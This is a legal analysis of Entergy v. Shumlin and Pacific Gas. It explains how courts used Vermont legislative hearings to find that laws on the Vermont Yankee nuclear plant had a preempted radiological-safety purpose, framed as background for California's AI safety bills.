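# Entergy v. Shumlin: legislators' statements as proof of a safety purpose, and what they could mean for California's SB 1047 and SB 53

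## Federal preemption, nuclear safety and the purpose of a state law

In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers Vermont, struck down two Vermont laws that let the state legislature close the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant by withholding its approval. The stated aims of both laws were economic and environmental, but the court concluded that the legislators had acted mainly out of concern about radiation, a subject on which states may not legislate. It based that conclusion largely on recordings of committee hearings and floor debates. Such recordings are part of a law's legislative history, the record of its making, which also includes committee reports and sponsors' statements.

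The decision is relevant to artificial intelligence because California's legislature has passed two bills on the safety of the most capable AI models. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 became law in 2025. Whether an opponent could use the two bills' legislative histories against SB 53 depends on what the nuclear cases require, and those cases rest on preemption doctrine.

### Preemption and its kinds

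Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution. In express preemption, a federal statute says that state laws on a subject must give way. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin 2023), a report for Congress, gives the example of the federal statute on employee benefit plans, which overrides any state law relating to such a plan. Conflict preemption does not require such wording. It applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule, or when the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. Field preemption, the broadest kind, applies when Congress has reserved a whole subject to the federal government. A state law on that subject is then preempted even if it agrees with the federal rules in every detail. Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers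 unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose".

### How the Atomic Energy Act divides power

Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to build and own reactors under federal licence and gave a federal commission exclusive control over nuclear materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and safety work in the 1970s. Neither body ever had authority over whether a region needs another power station or what its electricity should cost. States had regulated those matters for decades. When the U.S. Supreme Court first examined this division of power closely, in 1983, it thought it almost inconceivable that Congress had meant to leave them unregulated.

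Two savings clauses, provisions that preserve stated powers of the states, mark the boundary between federal and state authority. The first, now at 42 U.S.C. 2018, was in the original 1954 Act. It leaves intact the authority of federal, state and local agencies over the "generation, sale, or transmission of electric power" from licensed nuclear plants. Congress added the second, 42 U.S.C. 2021(k), in 1959, in amendments that kept the construction and operation of reactors in federal hands. It preserves state authority "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". This clause limits only the effect of the section it appears in and grants the states nothing new, but the Supreme Court took it as confirmation of a division Congress had made in 1954, in which the federal government regulates radiological safety, meaning protection against radiation hazards,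 and the states decide questions of need, reliability and cost.

The justices cited members of Congress to support that reading. The U.S. Supreme Court called one exchange from the 1954 House debate particularly instructive. Representative Yates asked whether the new commission would have to decide if the public needed a given reactor, and Representative Cole replied that existing federal and state authorities regulated that: "We do not touch that in any respect." The Court was willing to use a legislator's floor remark to interpret a federal statute, but in the same opinion it was much less willing to look into why state legislators had passed a law.

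The wording of section 2021(k) makes it hard to avoid examining a state's purpose. Most divisions of power depend on what a law regulates, but this one depends on the state's reason for regulating. A state may refuse to let anyone build a reactor because reactors cost too much, but federal law preempts that refusal if the reason is fear of a radiation leak. This is so even if the two refusals are identical word for word and have the same effect on the company that wanted to build.

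Spent fuel is a difficult case in practice. It remains radioactive for thousands of years, and the United States has no permanent place to put it. Legislators may worry that it will leak, or that the storage pools will fill up, forcing the reactor to stop and customers to pay for replacement power, and many people worry about both.

A state law's purpose is decisive when the law leaves construction and operation alone and deals with whether a plant should exist. But a state may not regulate how a company builds or runs a reactor for any reason. The Supreme Court added another limit in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), in which an employee of a nuclear company sued for emotional distress after making safety complaints. As Heflin explains, a state law with a "direct and substantial" effect on safety in building or operating a plant also falls within the federal field, whatever its purpose.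 The Court found that the employee's claim had no such effect and allowed it.

### Pacific Gas

California passed a law of that kind in 1976. It barred the state from certifying new nuclear plants until a state energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. No such method existed, so the condition amounted to a moratorium. Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in April 1983. Lawyers usually call that decision *Pacific Gas*.

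The utilities argued, among other things, that the moratorium rested on safety concerns and so lay within the federal field. California responded with an analysis by the Assembly committee that had proposed the bill, which described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, *not* safety related". The committee said the lack of an approved disposal method created a "clog" in the fuel cycle. Plants kept producing waste but storage space was limited, so costs would become unpredictably high or reactors would have to shut down. The bill left the safety of any disposal method to the federal government and required only that an approved method exist. The appeals court accepted this explanation, and so did the U.S. Supreme Court, which generally trusts federal appeals courts' readings of state law.

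The utilities tried to show that the state's economic rationale was a pretext for regulating safety. They pointed out that the moratorium would end once there was an approved method of waste disposal, however expensive it was. Justice White, writing for the majority, replied that nobody could estimate the costs until the federal government had settled on a method. The utilities also pointed out that California's utilities commission could already refuse individual plants on economic grounds. White saw no reason why the legislature could not make that judgment for all plants at once.

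The utilities' remaining argument relied on two related measures. The legislature had passed the moratorium as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would also have stopped new plants until someone solved the disposal problem. The initiative's stated reason was the threat of harm to the land and people of California. Voters rejected it. A companion provision, which did become law, ordered a study of whether building reactors underground was necessary for public health and safety. The utilities argued that because these measures had safety purposes, the Court should presume that the moratorium did too. White answered that the other measures were not before the Court, that Proposition 15 had not even passed, and that their pedigree did "not taint" the moratorium. Under *Pacific Gas*, then, a safety purpose in a failed measure does not automatically carry over to the measure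 that succeeds it. This matters for SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047, a bill on the same subject.

California therefore kept its moratorium, but the same opinion contains the sentence most dangerous to a state in a later case. White rejected the argument that a state may halt nuclear construction until the federal government has satisfied the state's safety concerns. A state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns falls squarely within the prohibited field", he wrote, so the Court had to determine whether California had a nonsafety rationale. Three pages later he warned that "inquiry into legislative motive is often an unsatisfactory venture", because the reason one legislator votes for a bill need not be the reason scores of others do. The Court declined to look for California's true motive and accepted the economic purpose the state had given.

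White had another reason, specific to electricity, for not looking into the state's motives. A state determined to keep nuclear plants out could do so anyway by refusing them certificates one at a time on economic grounds, so searching for its motives would be pointless. If states misused this power, Congress could deal with it.

The two passages are difficult to apply together. If a safety purpose invalidates a state law, a court has to identify the law's purpose, and *Pacific Gas* gives little guidance on how hard it should look. A state can read the decision to mean that a court should look no further once an official report gives one credible economic reason. A plant owner can answer that California simply had good evidence, and that a state with worse evidence should lose. White did not have to choose between these readings, and his opinion discusses no hearing at which California's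 legislators gave radiation as their reason for voting.

Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed that California should win but objected to the sentence about safety. Blackmun wrote that it was unnecessary, since the Court had already found that California's concern was economic, and that it was also wrong. In his view, the federal field covers how to build and operate a plant safely, while the state decides whether to have one at all. He would have upheld a ban on construction even if legislators had passed it because they feared a core meltdown, since their motive doesn't change how much a ban hampers federal policy. His approach would have spared courts what he called "the elusive test of legislative motive".

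It attracted only two votes. In *English* the Court repeated the sentence about safety and explained that it had defined the federal field partly "by reference to the motivation behind the state law". The Second Circuit relied on that passage in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*. The justices divided over legislators' motives in a 2019 case about uranium mining, but produced no majority opinion, and Heflin concludes that *Pacific Gas* still controls.

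### Vermont Yankee and its two licences

Vermont Yankee, a boiling water reactor in the town of Vernon, opened in 1972 under a forty-year federal licence that was due to expire on 21 March 2012. A joint venture of eight New England utilities owned it until 2002, when Entergy, a power company, bought it. The plant produced about a third of the electricity that Vermont consumed, according to *Entergy Nuclear Vt. Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2012), the trial ruling in the same dispute by the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont. Utilities in neighbouring states bought the remaining 45 per cent of its output. Under Entergy it was a merchant generator, a plant that sells on the open wholesale market rather than to captive local customers. Entergy applied to the NRC in January 2006 for another twenty years, and in March 2011 the NRC renewed the licence to 2032.

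Besides federal permission, a nuclear power plant in Vermont needs a certificate of public good, a state permit issued by the Vermont Public Service Board. The Board had granted one when it approved the sale to Entergy in June 2002, citing the likely economic benefit to Vermont's ratepayers, and that certificate also expired on 21 March 2012. Entergy knew it would have to apply again, because in a 2002 memorandum with the state it had accepted the Board's jurisdiction over a renewal and promised not to claim that federal law preempted it. The NRC likewise wrote in a 2007 report on the plant that once it had renewed a licence, state regulators and the owners would ultimately decide whether the plant kept running, on grounds such as the need for power. Judge Carney quoted that report in a concurring opinion in the Second Circuit.

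Normally the Board would have made the state's decision, and Entergy could have appealed to the Vermont Supreme Court. But Act 74 of 2005 required the legislature's consent to store any spent fuel produced after 21 March 2012, and Act 160 of 2006 required its consent to operate the plant after that date. The legislature never consented, and Entergy sued in April 2011. It won in the trial court and on appeal. Less than two weeks after the appeal ruling, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee anyway, citing low natural gas prices and the low wholesale electricity prices that resulted. The reactor shut down permanently in December 2014.

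Vermont defended its laws much as California had, by pointing to their stated purposes. These were a more diverse supply of renewable power and lower costs, both of which *Pacific Gas* allows. But Vermont had no committee report like California's to support them. Instead, it had many hours of audio recordings in which legislators, regulators and witnesses discussed the bills and, often, the dangers of radiation. Entergy's case depended heavily on whether statements at a hearing can prove a law's purpose.

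## Vermont's Act 160: hearings on who decides whether the plant keeps running

Act 160, which Vermont's governor signed on 18 May 2006, was the broader of the two laws because it covered the plant's operation as well as its spent fuel. Some of the most damaging remarks in the case came from the hearings on the act.

### What the law required

Act 160 barred any nuclear plant in Vermont from operating past the date on its certificate of public good unless the legislature approved and found that operation would "promote the general welfare". The Public Service Board could begin its own proceedings from July 2008 if the legislature had not acted by then, but could not issue a new certificate until the legislature approved. The Act set no deadline for legislators. If they never voted, or the two chambers disagreed, Vermont Yankee's certificate would lapse on 21 March 2012 and the plant would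 have to close.

Vermont's ordinary rules protect a licence holder more than Act 160 did. When an agency must hold hearings on a renewal, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides, and the Vermont Supreme Court can review the Board's decisions. Under Act 160, legislators could let the certificate lapse by not passing a bill, which would leave no decision for a court to review. The Second Circuit gave this as one reason for hearing a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid as written, in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*.

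The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Decision and Order on the Merits of Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2012) quotes a hearing held on 19 April 2006, while the bill was still in committee. A deputy commissioner of the Department of Public Service, the agency that represents the public in energy matters, warned that if the legislature did nothing, it would in effect be refusing to let the plant keep running. The deputy commissioner suggested a clause that would treat silence past a certain date as approval. The next day, two utilities that bought the plant's power also asked for a firm date. The final law included neither the clause nor a firm date. In the Senate's version, the Board decided before the legislature, and one House committee member worried that legislators would feel pressure to agree if the Board found an economic benefit. The House reversed the order and adopted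 the new version 130 to 0.

The Act's opening section set out its aims. The legislature was to weigh whether Vermont needed the power, "the economics and environmental impacts" of long-term nuclear waste storage, and the choice among power sources. The section placed waste storage within a "larger societal discussion of broader economic and environmental issues" and required the process to leave time to look for cheaper alternatives. Another provision required the Board to use current cost-benefit assumptions instead of those behind the old certificate.

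Those aims do not mention radiation. The part of the text that Entergy could use was section 254, which set up a fact-finding process for the legislature and required the Department to study "long-term environmental, economic, and public health issues". These included dry cask storage, in which spent fuel sits in sealed metal cylinders on a concrete pad. The Act did not define "public health issues", and the trial court treated that as a reason to turn to the hearings. Entergy (2012) argued on appeal that the text of Act 160 itself showed a safety purpose. The phrase alone proves little, because Vermont's existing test for new gas and electric facilities already covered effects on "the public health and safety", and a power plant can harm people's health in ways unrelated to radiation.

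### The hearings

The Senate Finance Committee held its first hearing on 1 February 2006, a week after Entergy asked the NRC to renew the plant's licence. The Second Circuit thought the timing was revealing, though the application also gave the state a reason to consider the plant's future after 2012. The bill's first draft would have barred a plant from applying to the NRC without a state certificate. A Department witness advised that federal law would probably preempt such a ban, and the Act as passed did not contain it.

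A member of the Vermont State Nuclear Advisory Panel told the committee that day that the Board was "not allowed to think about safety, as you know", but went on to discuss safety at some length. The witness believed that the NRC treats safety as "an on off situation", but that a plant that passes can still carry degrees of risk. The witness suggested that if raising the plant's output added measurable risk, perhaps someone should compensate the state. When the chair told the witness to keep to "economic risks", the witness answered that "a safety problem has economic implications".

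On 28 February the committee heard from a law professor who had once chaired the Board. The professor's advice, a fair summary of *Pacific Gas*, was that federal law preempts a state's concerns about radiological safety, so Vermont had to decide on other grounds, "anything from aesthetics to the obvious ones about financial implication", or the reliability of the grid. A senator replied, "I understand that only the feds are allowed to think of safety issues", and added, "we carefully don't use that word here". The professor said that the word seemed to be somewhere in the draft. The senator then asked whether, "even though these really are about safety issues, in a lot of cases", it would "mess things up" to ask the Board to deal with them.

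The Second Circuit quoted only the first part of that exchange, but the second part is worse for Vermont. A legislator trying to stay within the law might well avoid the word "safety". It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a senator who thinks the issues really are about safety and wants to know whether the bill can still address them.

On 2 March, the Board's chairman testified on a new draft and pointed to a clause on public engagement that called for discussion of "economic, environmental and safety issues". The chairman warned that someone might later suggest the legislature's decision was "really based on that safety discussion". The committee chair asked whether "environmental safety" would do, heard that effects on the environment were a permitted subject, and replied with the best-known line from the hearings: "Okay, let's find another word for safety." The Board's chairman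 then raised the draft's references to public health. A senator asked whether they were not supposed to talk about public health, and the chairman said it depended on whether it was radiological. A Department official gave similar advice and, according to *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, recommended that "some alternative language be placed into the bill". The legislature's chief counsel also advised the committee on drafting around the word "safety".

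The clause at issue listed topics for public meetings and studies, not grounds on which the state could refuse permission. This is not clear from the chair's remark alone. The final Act uses the phrase "economic and environmental issues" in that clause, but "public health issues" remains elsewhere in the Act.

Later the same day another member of the committee said that if legislators based the law on what they learned from constituents, most of that would be about safety. The senator then asked whether the federal authorities would overturn "all of our work" because it was based on safety, and added, "That's all it's going to be based on." So the remark may describe the voters' reasons as much as the committee's. But after the committee had agreed to strike references to safety, one senator still wanted the legislature to receive the Board's information on "cost/benefit, their studies, and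 safety questions".

Price came up at the same hearings, often in more detail than safety did. Vermont utilities had a favourable contract with the plant until 2012, but one senator complained that after that there was "absolutely no requirement that VY sell us a kilowatt of power". On 14 March, a senator on the Finance Committee presented the bill to the full Senate and left safety to the NRC, saying that "this bill is not about the safety of nuclear fission". That senator focused on volatile prices, the Entergy contract, a Hydro-Québec contract that would run out in 2020, and the state's need for "every bit of leverage". The Second Circuit omitted this speech from its account of the hearings, even though it cited a precedent that ranks the floor manager's statement among the most reliable kinds of legislative history. The speech did not wholly help Vermont, since the senator also told colleagues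 that they would not find the word "safety" anywhere in the bill.

On 22 March, one senator gave both sides evidence. At a Senate hearing, the senator asked whether Vermont wanted "another 40 years worth of radioactive materials" and said that people who lived near the plant were worried. Later that day, the senator told a House committee that a nuclear accident is far worse than a broken windmill blade, and that the potential for one was enough to make the legislature feel it had to make the decision. A few minutes later, the senator said the state would like "some bargaining leverage" when it negotiated for power.

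Members of the House committee had also learned to avoid the word "safety". When a representative described the earlier storage law as a "safety gap" measure on 29 March, a colleague interrupted to say that "we don't say safety when we're talking Vermont Yankee in this room". On 20 April a member of that committee said the bill was designed to examine "all risks, not just how much the power is going to cost". At the same session another representative argued that if Vermonters could not get enough power at a good enough price, "there's no reason to have this plant operate".

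### Five kinds of statement

These remarks fall into five kinds: concern about safety, awareness of preemption, advice to use other words, distrust of the federal regulator, and other aims. Some are better evidence than others of why the legislature passed the law.

Concern about safety is the most direct evidence, because it shows that the speaker was thinking about the subject the state could not regulate. It counts most when the speaker gives it as the reason for the bill, as the senator with the windmill did. Often, though, legislators are only passing on what constituents have told them, or asking a witness about accidents because accidents cost money. A senator can also fear a leak but vote for a bill because it might produce cheaper electricity.

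A remark about preemption shows that the speaker knew where the legal limit lay, but by itself it doesn't show whether the speaker meant to cross it. A legislature determined to obey federal law would ask the law professor the same questions and get the same answers. Such remarks help prove a safety purpose only alongside evidence that legislators still had that purpose after hearing the advice, which is why the senator's "even though these really are about safety issues" matters so much.

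The Second Circuit gave great weight to the advice to use other words, and described "a consistent effort" by those who drafted and passed Act 160 to obscure the record. Such advice shows that somebody thought the existing text was legally risky. But if a draft asks a state board to look into safety and a lawyer explains that the board may not, removing the reference is compliance. Comparing what the law would have done before the edit with what it did afterward distinguishes compliance from concealment. In Act 160, the edit changed the topics for public discussion but left the legislature free to close the plant for any reason by taking no action. That helps Entergy, though a legislature interested only in the price of electricity would have wanted the same power.

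The Act 160 record shows little distrust of the federal regulator. The clearest example is the advisory panel member's "on off" remark. In principle, such distrust is serious evidence of a safety purpose, because under *Pacific Gas* a state may not substitute its own judgment of nuclear safety for the NRC's. But complaining about a federal agency is also ordinary politics, and a state may take its complaints to the agency. The panel member was asking for compensation, not a stricter standard.

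Vermont can cite legislators' statements of aims other than safety, chiefly about price, bargaining power and alternative sources of electricity. A court has reason to discount such statements when the speakers have been told to talk about economics. The remarks about bargaining power are more credible, because a legislature looking for a safe excuse is unlikely to have chosen one that invited a separate constitutional challenge. Entergy's suit also attacked Vermont's efforts to extract a cheap contract, and the trial court found that they violated the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. The Second Circuit reversed that part of the ruling as premature because no such contract existed yet, but it agreed that the record showed Vermont was interested in favourable prices.

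The Second Circuit accepted that many legislators probably also had permissible concerns, but it agreed with the trial court that radiological safety was the primary purpose of Act 160. It turned to the recordings only after finding the purposes stated in the Act unconvincing.

### Why the court rejected the stated aims

Act 160's stated aims included diverse supply and lower cost. In its opening brief on appeal, the State of Vermont grouped the Act with older state policies to promote energy efficiency, favor renewable generation within Vermont and plan to rely less on nuclear power.

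*Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* responds with the history of the electricity market. When the Supreme Court decided *Pacific Gas*, most Americans bought power from a local monopoly that owned its plants, so its customers had to pay if storing a reactor's waste became expensive. Federal laws and orders between 1978 and 1996 opened the transmission lines to independent producers, and many utilities sold their plants. Vermont Yankee became a merchant generator in a New England-wide market, and Vermont's utilities could buy from its competitors.

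Vermont argued that closing the plant would diversify its energy supply, citing testimony from its former director of utility planning that closure would make room in the market for renewable sources. The court replied that the plant supplied only a third of the state's power and that Vermont could order its utilities to buy renewable electricity whether or not the plant was running. It also noted that in 2011 the state had let its utilities buy power from Seabrook, a merchant nuclear plant in New Hampshire, which was hard to reconcile with a policy of moving away from nuclear power. The Board had concluded in 2002 that, without Vermont Yankee, utilities would have to replace much of its power with fossil fuels.

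The court gave the same answer to the argument about cost. If Entergy charged too much, the utilities could buy power elsewhere, and closing the plant would not give them any new suppliers. The court added that in 2006 the Board had expected replacement power to cost more. The Board's finding is less useful than it looks, because it concerned a shutdown in about 2008, when the utilities still had their favourable contract.

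Finally, Vermont argued that the state might have to pay if Entergy went bankrupt and abandoned the plant. The court gave this little weight because the NRC requires owners to put money for dismantling a plant into a separate fund. But the court also quoted a ruling that owners may not spend those funds on storing spent fuel. Vermont had most reason to fear storage costs, since no federal repository was in prospect. Judge Carney, who reluctantly agreed with the result, pointed out that only Vermonters would bear the consequences if Entergy's arrangements proved inadequate.

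The merchant-generator argument is therefore strong against the aims Vermont chose to defend, since closing the plant would have barely changed what the state's utilities could buy. It does not refute the view, voiced by at least one representative, that a state gains too little from hosting a reactor that doesn't have to supply it with power. The court said in a footnote that merchant status ruled out only the economic arguments Vermont had offered. A weak economic case also does not prove a safety motive, because legislators sometimes pass laws that will not achieve what they hope. But the merchant-generator argument did leave Vermont without the explanation that the Supreme Court had accepted from California.

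### Statements made about two other measures

Entergy also had recordings from later debates about the same plant. Act 189, which became law in June 2008, ordered an audit of Vermont Yankee to help the legislature decide the plant's future. It began as a bill for an "independent safety assessment". Between the third and fourth drafts, the committee removed the word "safety" in most places or replaced it with words such as "operational" or "emergency". The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont found little change in substance. The bill's title became "A Comprehensive Vertical Audit and Reliability Assessment". A senator told a House committee that the bill referred to reliability "because safety is not within our purview".

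In March 2008 the Department's director of public advocacy gave that House committee a presentation called "Preemption from 50,000 Feet". The director told members to "be careful about the record you're making" and said that reliability was something to talk about "where maybe safety is not". A Department member also gave the committee a handout called "Everything You Wanted to Ask About Preemption But Shouldn't". During the Senate debate one senator had mentioned public concern about the adequacy of the NRC's inspections, a clearer example of distrust than anything in the Act 160 hearings.

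The contents of the audit are better evidence than the coaching. At trial, a consultant who helped oversee the audit conceded that every system it reviewed, apart from the transformer and switchyard, was at least partly related to safety. The audit left out the turbine and generator, which turn the plant's steam into electricity. The consultant agreed that these affect reliability and not safety, so an audit about reliability would have had good reason to include them.

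S.289, introduced in February 2010, would have given Vermont Yankee the approval that Act 160 required. In January, Entergy had disclosed a leak of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the Senate rejected the bill 26 to 4. A Department commissioner called public health and safety questions "sort of priority one". A senator brought up safety on the floor, said "I'm not supposed to talk about that", and added that it was in everybody's mind. Senators also complained about the price Entergy was offering, and Peter Shumlin, who later became governor, treated the leak as proof that the plant was unreliable. The NRC later concluded that the leak had not harmed public health.

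S.289 is good evidence of why senators withheld approval in 2010, but not of why the legislature passed Act 160 in 2006, because Vermont legislators serve two-year terms and there had been two elections in between. Another 2010 bill, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to removing the requirement of legislative approval*, proposed to abolish the power that Act 160 had created, and nobody would use its sponsors' views to explain why the earlier law was passed.

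The trial court stated that the events of 2010 had no bearing on what legislators intended when they passed the three Acts. The Second Circuit was a little less strict. It called the history of Act 189 "an imperfect indicator" of the earlier laws' purpose, and it quoted a Supreme Court warning that later legislative history is "a hazardous basis" for inferring what an earlier Congress intended. For S.289, it also repeated the line from *Pacific Gas* that the pedigree of a failed measure does "not taint" a separate law. It still described the statements on both measures. It explained that it had reached its conclusion about Act 160 without S.289, but that the bill's record would "confirm our analysis".

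## Vermont's Act 74: spent fuel and safety terms moved into a side agreement

Act 74 became law on 21 June 2005, eleven months before Act 160, and dealt only with spent fuel. Like Act 160, it made the plant's future depend on a vote by the legislature. But it came with a separate agreement in which Entergy promised specific safety measures.

### Why Entergy needed a new law

A 1977 law barred anyone from building a spent-fuel storage facility in Vermont unless the legislature found that it promoted the general good of the state. Two years later the legislature exempted "any temporary storage by Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation" at its site (*10 V.S.A. § 6505*). That company, a joint venture, sold the plant to Entergy in 2002.

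The exception became important in 2003, when Entergy decided to raise the plant's output by a fifth. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, the extra fuel would have filled the existing storage in 2008, about 18 months earlier than planned, and the reactor would then have had to stop. Entergy wanted to move fuel into a dry cask system that the NRC had already approved. But in April 2004 the state attorney general's office advised that the exception belonged to the former owner, not the site. Entergy unsuccessfully asked the legislature to change "Corporation" to "Station". In March 2005 Entergy proposed a bill under which the new storage would need approval only from the Public Service Board.

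Legislators agreed to give the Board that job but wanted something in return. The bill introduced in the House that May would have charged Entergy at least $4 million a year for as long as spent fuel stayed in Vermont, even after the plant closed. Its findings justified the charge as fairness between generations, since later Vermonters would live with the waste without getting the electricity. Entergy objected to a liability with no end date and settled with legislative leaders on a fixed series of payments into a clean energy fund, totaling about $15.6 million by 2012. The House replaced both the charge and the findings that supported it.

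### How a limit on storage could close a reactor

Under section 6522, the core of the Act, the Board could grant a certificate of public good for new storage after finding that Entergy had the money to manage the fuel, a commitment to remove it from Vermont, a plan for doing so, and a record of "substantial compliance" with any memoranda of understanding with the state.

Subsection (c)(2) of the Act limited the fuel stored under a certificate to what the plant produced up to 21 March 2012. The last sentence of subsection (c)(4) required approval from the General Assembly, Vermont's legislature, to store any fuel produced after that date.

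A reactor cannot run without producing spent fuel, and Entergy had nowhere else to put it. Vermont conceded in the trial court that without a legislative vote the plant would essentially have no state authority to operate after the cut-off. As with Act 160, legislators faced no deadline, and no court could review their failure to act.

Entergy's concrete pad was designed for 36 casks, enough to keep the plant running until 2032, so lack of space does not explain the limit. The trial court also noted that nothing else in that chapter of Vermont law required legislators to approve storage in an existing facility. But the Act was partly a concession. If the attorney general's office was right, Entergy would otherwise have needed the legislature's permission to build any new storage in 2005.

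### The 2005 memorandum

Entergy and the Department of Public Service signed the 2005 memorandum on the day Act 74 became law. As *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* describes it, Entergy had to:

- place the storage pad at least a hundred feet from a floodplain;
- space the casks to allow access to each one "to the greatest extent possible";
- arrange the fuel in the storage pool so that cooler assemblies surrounded the hottest ones;
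- monitor the temperature of the casks, check their radiation by hand every month and report the results to the Department;
- study whether a nearby riverbank might erode and collapse.

The memorandum also barred waste from outside Vermont, required Entergy to remove its own high-level waste "as quickly as possible", and provided for barriers to hide the casks.

The riverbank study went further than the flood analysis the NRC had required for the same facility. Entergy considered the feared collapse "not credible" but agreed to do the study. The Second Circuit lists the study among the memorandum's terms, though it says in a footnote that the Board imposed it. The trial court instead lists it among the conditions the Board added when it approved the storage in April 2006. If the trial court is right, the study is poor evidence of what legislators wanted in 2005.

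Act 74 contained versions of only two of these terms. It limited storage to Vermont Yankee's own fuel and required a commitment to remove that fuel from the state. It covered the others by requiring a finding of "substantial compliance" with memoranda, which the Second Circuit treated as incorporating the 2005 memorandum into the Act. The court's reading was fair in practice, because Entergy could not get its certificate without keeping its promises.

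### The waiver

In the memorandum, Entergy also waived any claim that federal law preempted its obligations. The Second Circuit wrote that this waiver "clearly demonstrates" that the legislature and the Board doubted whether their actions would survive a challenge. It said in a footnote that it cited the clause only as evidence of intent and was not deciding whether a company can waive preemption. But it also cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that preemption is a federal power that a private party cannot waive.

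The trial court ruled only on the waiver in the 2002 memorandum. It held that Entergy had accepted the Board's authority to decide on a renewal but had not promised to accept a later law giving that decision to legislators. It doubted that even a broader waiver could give Vermont a power that Congress had kept for itself. Vermont also argued that Entergy had lost the right to challenge Act 74 by lobbying for it. The court answered that Entergy's own draft had not included the vote on storage after 2012.

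The 2005 waiver is weak evidence of the legislature's intent by itself. The Department negotiated it, and Entergy had signed similar waivers in earlier memoranda, so the clause may have been routine. Even a state confident of its legal position might want to avoid a lawsuit. The waiver is stronger evidence when combined with testimony about why the safety terms were in a memorandum.

### Moving the safety terms out of the bill

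The committees heard more than a dozen witnesses on the safety of spent-fuel storage. An expert hired by the legislature's counsel told members that they could not address many of the public's concerns "directly the way they want them to be addressed". When one legislator called dry cask storage a safety issue, the expert advised against approaching it "from the point of view of safety at all". In the House Natural Resources Committee, one member mentioned radiological safety, and another replied that they could not say anything about it: "It can only be about economics and aesthetics."

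That last remark is a rough but fairly accurate summary of *Pacific Gas*, and a legislator trying to obey the law could have made it. An exchange about hiding the casks is harder to defend, because an official suggested a permitted reason for a measure that might have had a forbidden one. A representative raised the "creative use of statute" and asked about someone who had a safety issue in mind but wanted to screen the casks so they couldn't be seen from the river. A Department witness replied that the legislature could treat this as a matter of "aesthetics".

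Near the end of the committee's work, a representative said approvingly that "the findings have been emasculated and sanitized". The findings no longer mentioned high-level nuclear waste or that it remains dangerous for 100,000 years. The remark shows that at least one member saw the editing as a way to hide the subject. Removing this language did not change what Entergy had to do, because findings only explain a law. The committee had also replaced the findings about fairness between generations, which would have helped Vermont in court.

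The statements about the memorandum are stronger evidence, because they concern binding obligations. The state's legislative council told a Senate committee that an earlier draft of the bill had contained a "laundry list" of cask-related issues and that the memorandum now covered them. A Department official testified that the federal government had jurisdiction over radiological safety, so anything involving it was "better to have in an agreed upon MOU" than in the bill. On the Senate floor, one senator praised this arrangement and thought it might save the Act from a preemption challenge. Jay Thayer, then an Entergy vice president, testified at trial that some of the memorandum's technical requirements had come from the legislature.

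The requirements dropped from the Act 74 bill were put into an agreement that Entergy had to honour, which looks much more like concealment than compliance. In Act 160, by contrast, removing the word "safety" changed only a list of topics for discussion.

Vermont's best answer is that Entergy consented, and a company may promise more than its regulator demands. But Entergy needed the new law to keep the reactor running past 2008, so it could hardly refuse. In a separate case, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that Entergy was "reasonable and prudent" in giving in to the state's demands.

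### Safety requirements and safety motives

A court can tell from the text alone that a monthly radiation check is a safety requirement, whatever legislators intended. Under *Pacific Gas*, a state may not regulate how a company operates a plant even for reasons unrelated to safety. The vote on storage after 2012, by contrast, set no standard for casks or fuel, and legislators could have wanted it for many reasons, so its validity depended on their motive.

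Some terms of the memorandum are less clearly about safety than the radiation checks. A rule about floodplains could be ordinary land-use planning, and a state might refuse other states' waste simply because it does not want to be a dumping ground. The arrangement of hot and cool fuel, however, has no obvious purpose except safety.

The Second Circuit used the safety requirements as evidence of motive. It had already rejected Vermont's economic aims in its analysis of Act 160, and it said the memorandum's terms showed that neither a diverse power supply nor lower costs was the main reason for Act 74. The inference is strong for the conditions on storage before 2012 but weaker for the vote, because legislators who wanted careful monitoring of the casks could have had another reason for wanting a say over the plant's future.

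On 1 June 2005 a witness, Richard Cowart, gave the Senate Finance Committee such a reason. He said Vermont's utilities would have leverage to obtain a favourable contract because the Board and the General Assembly would review the plant, and that without those reviews the utilities would be "just like any other buyer". The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont quoted this testimony when it discussed Entergy's commerce claim, but not when it considered the purpose of Act 74.

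Many remarks in the Senate debate two days later were about the casks. One senator said the goal was "the safest possible storage for spent fuel rods while they're in Vermont", which explains the conditions on storage but not the vote in 2012. Another said that safety was "not for sale" and claimed to have favoured anything that would increase "the role of our safety oversight". This comes closer to explaining the vote, since a power to withhold approval is a form of oversight.

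Distrust of the NRC links safety to the vote more directly, and it appears more often in the record of Act 74 than in the record of Act 160. Witnesses urged the legislature to keep oversight of the casks because there was "very little faith in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", and one legislator expressed more trust in the General Assembly than in the NRC.

Vermont pointed to other remarks showing that one legislator resented Entergy's threat to close the plant before 2012 and that others feared the company would abandon the plant. The trial court was not persuaded that the legislature would have required the vote for these reasons alone.

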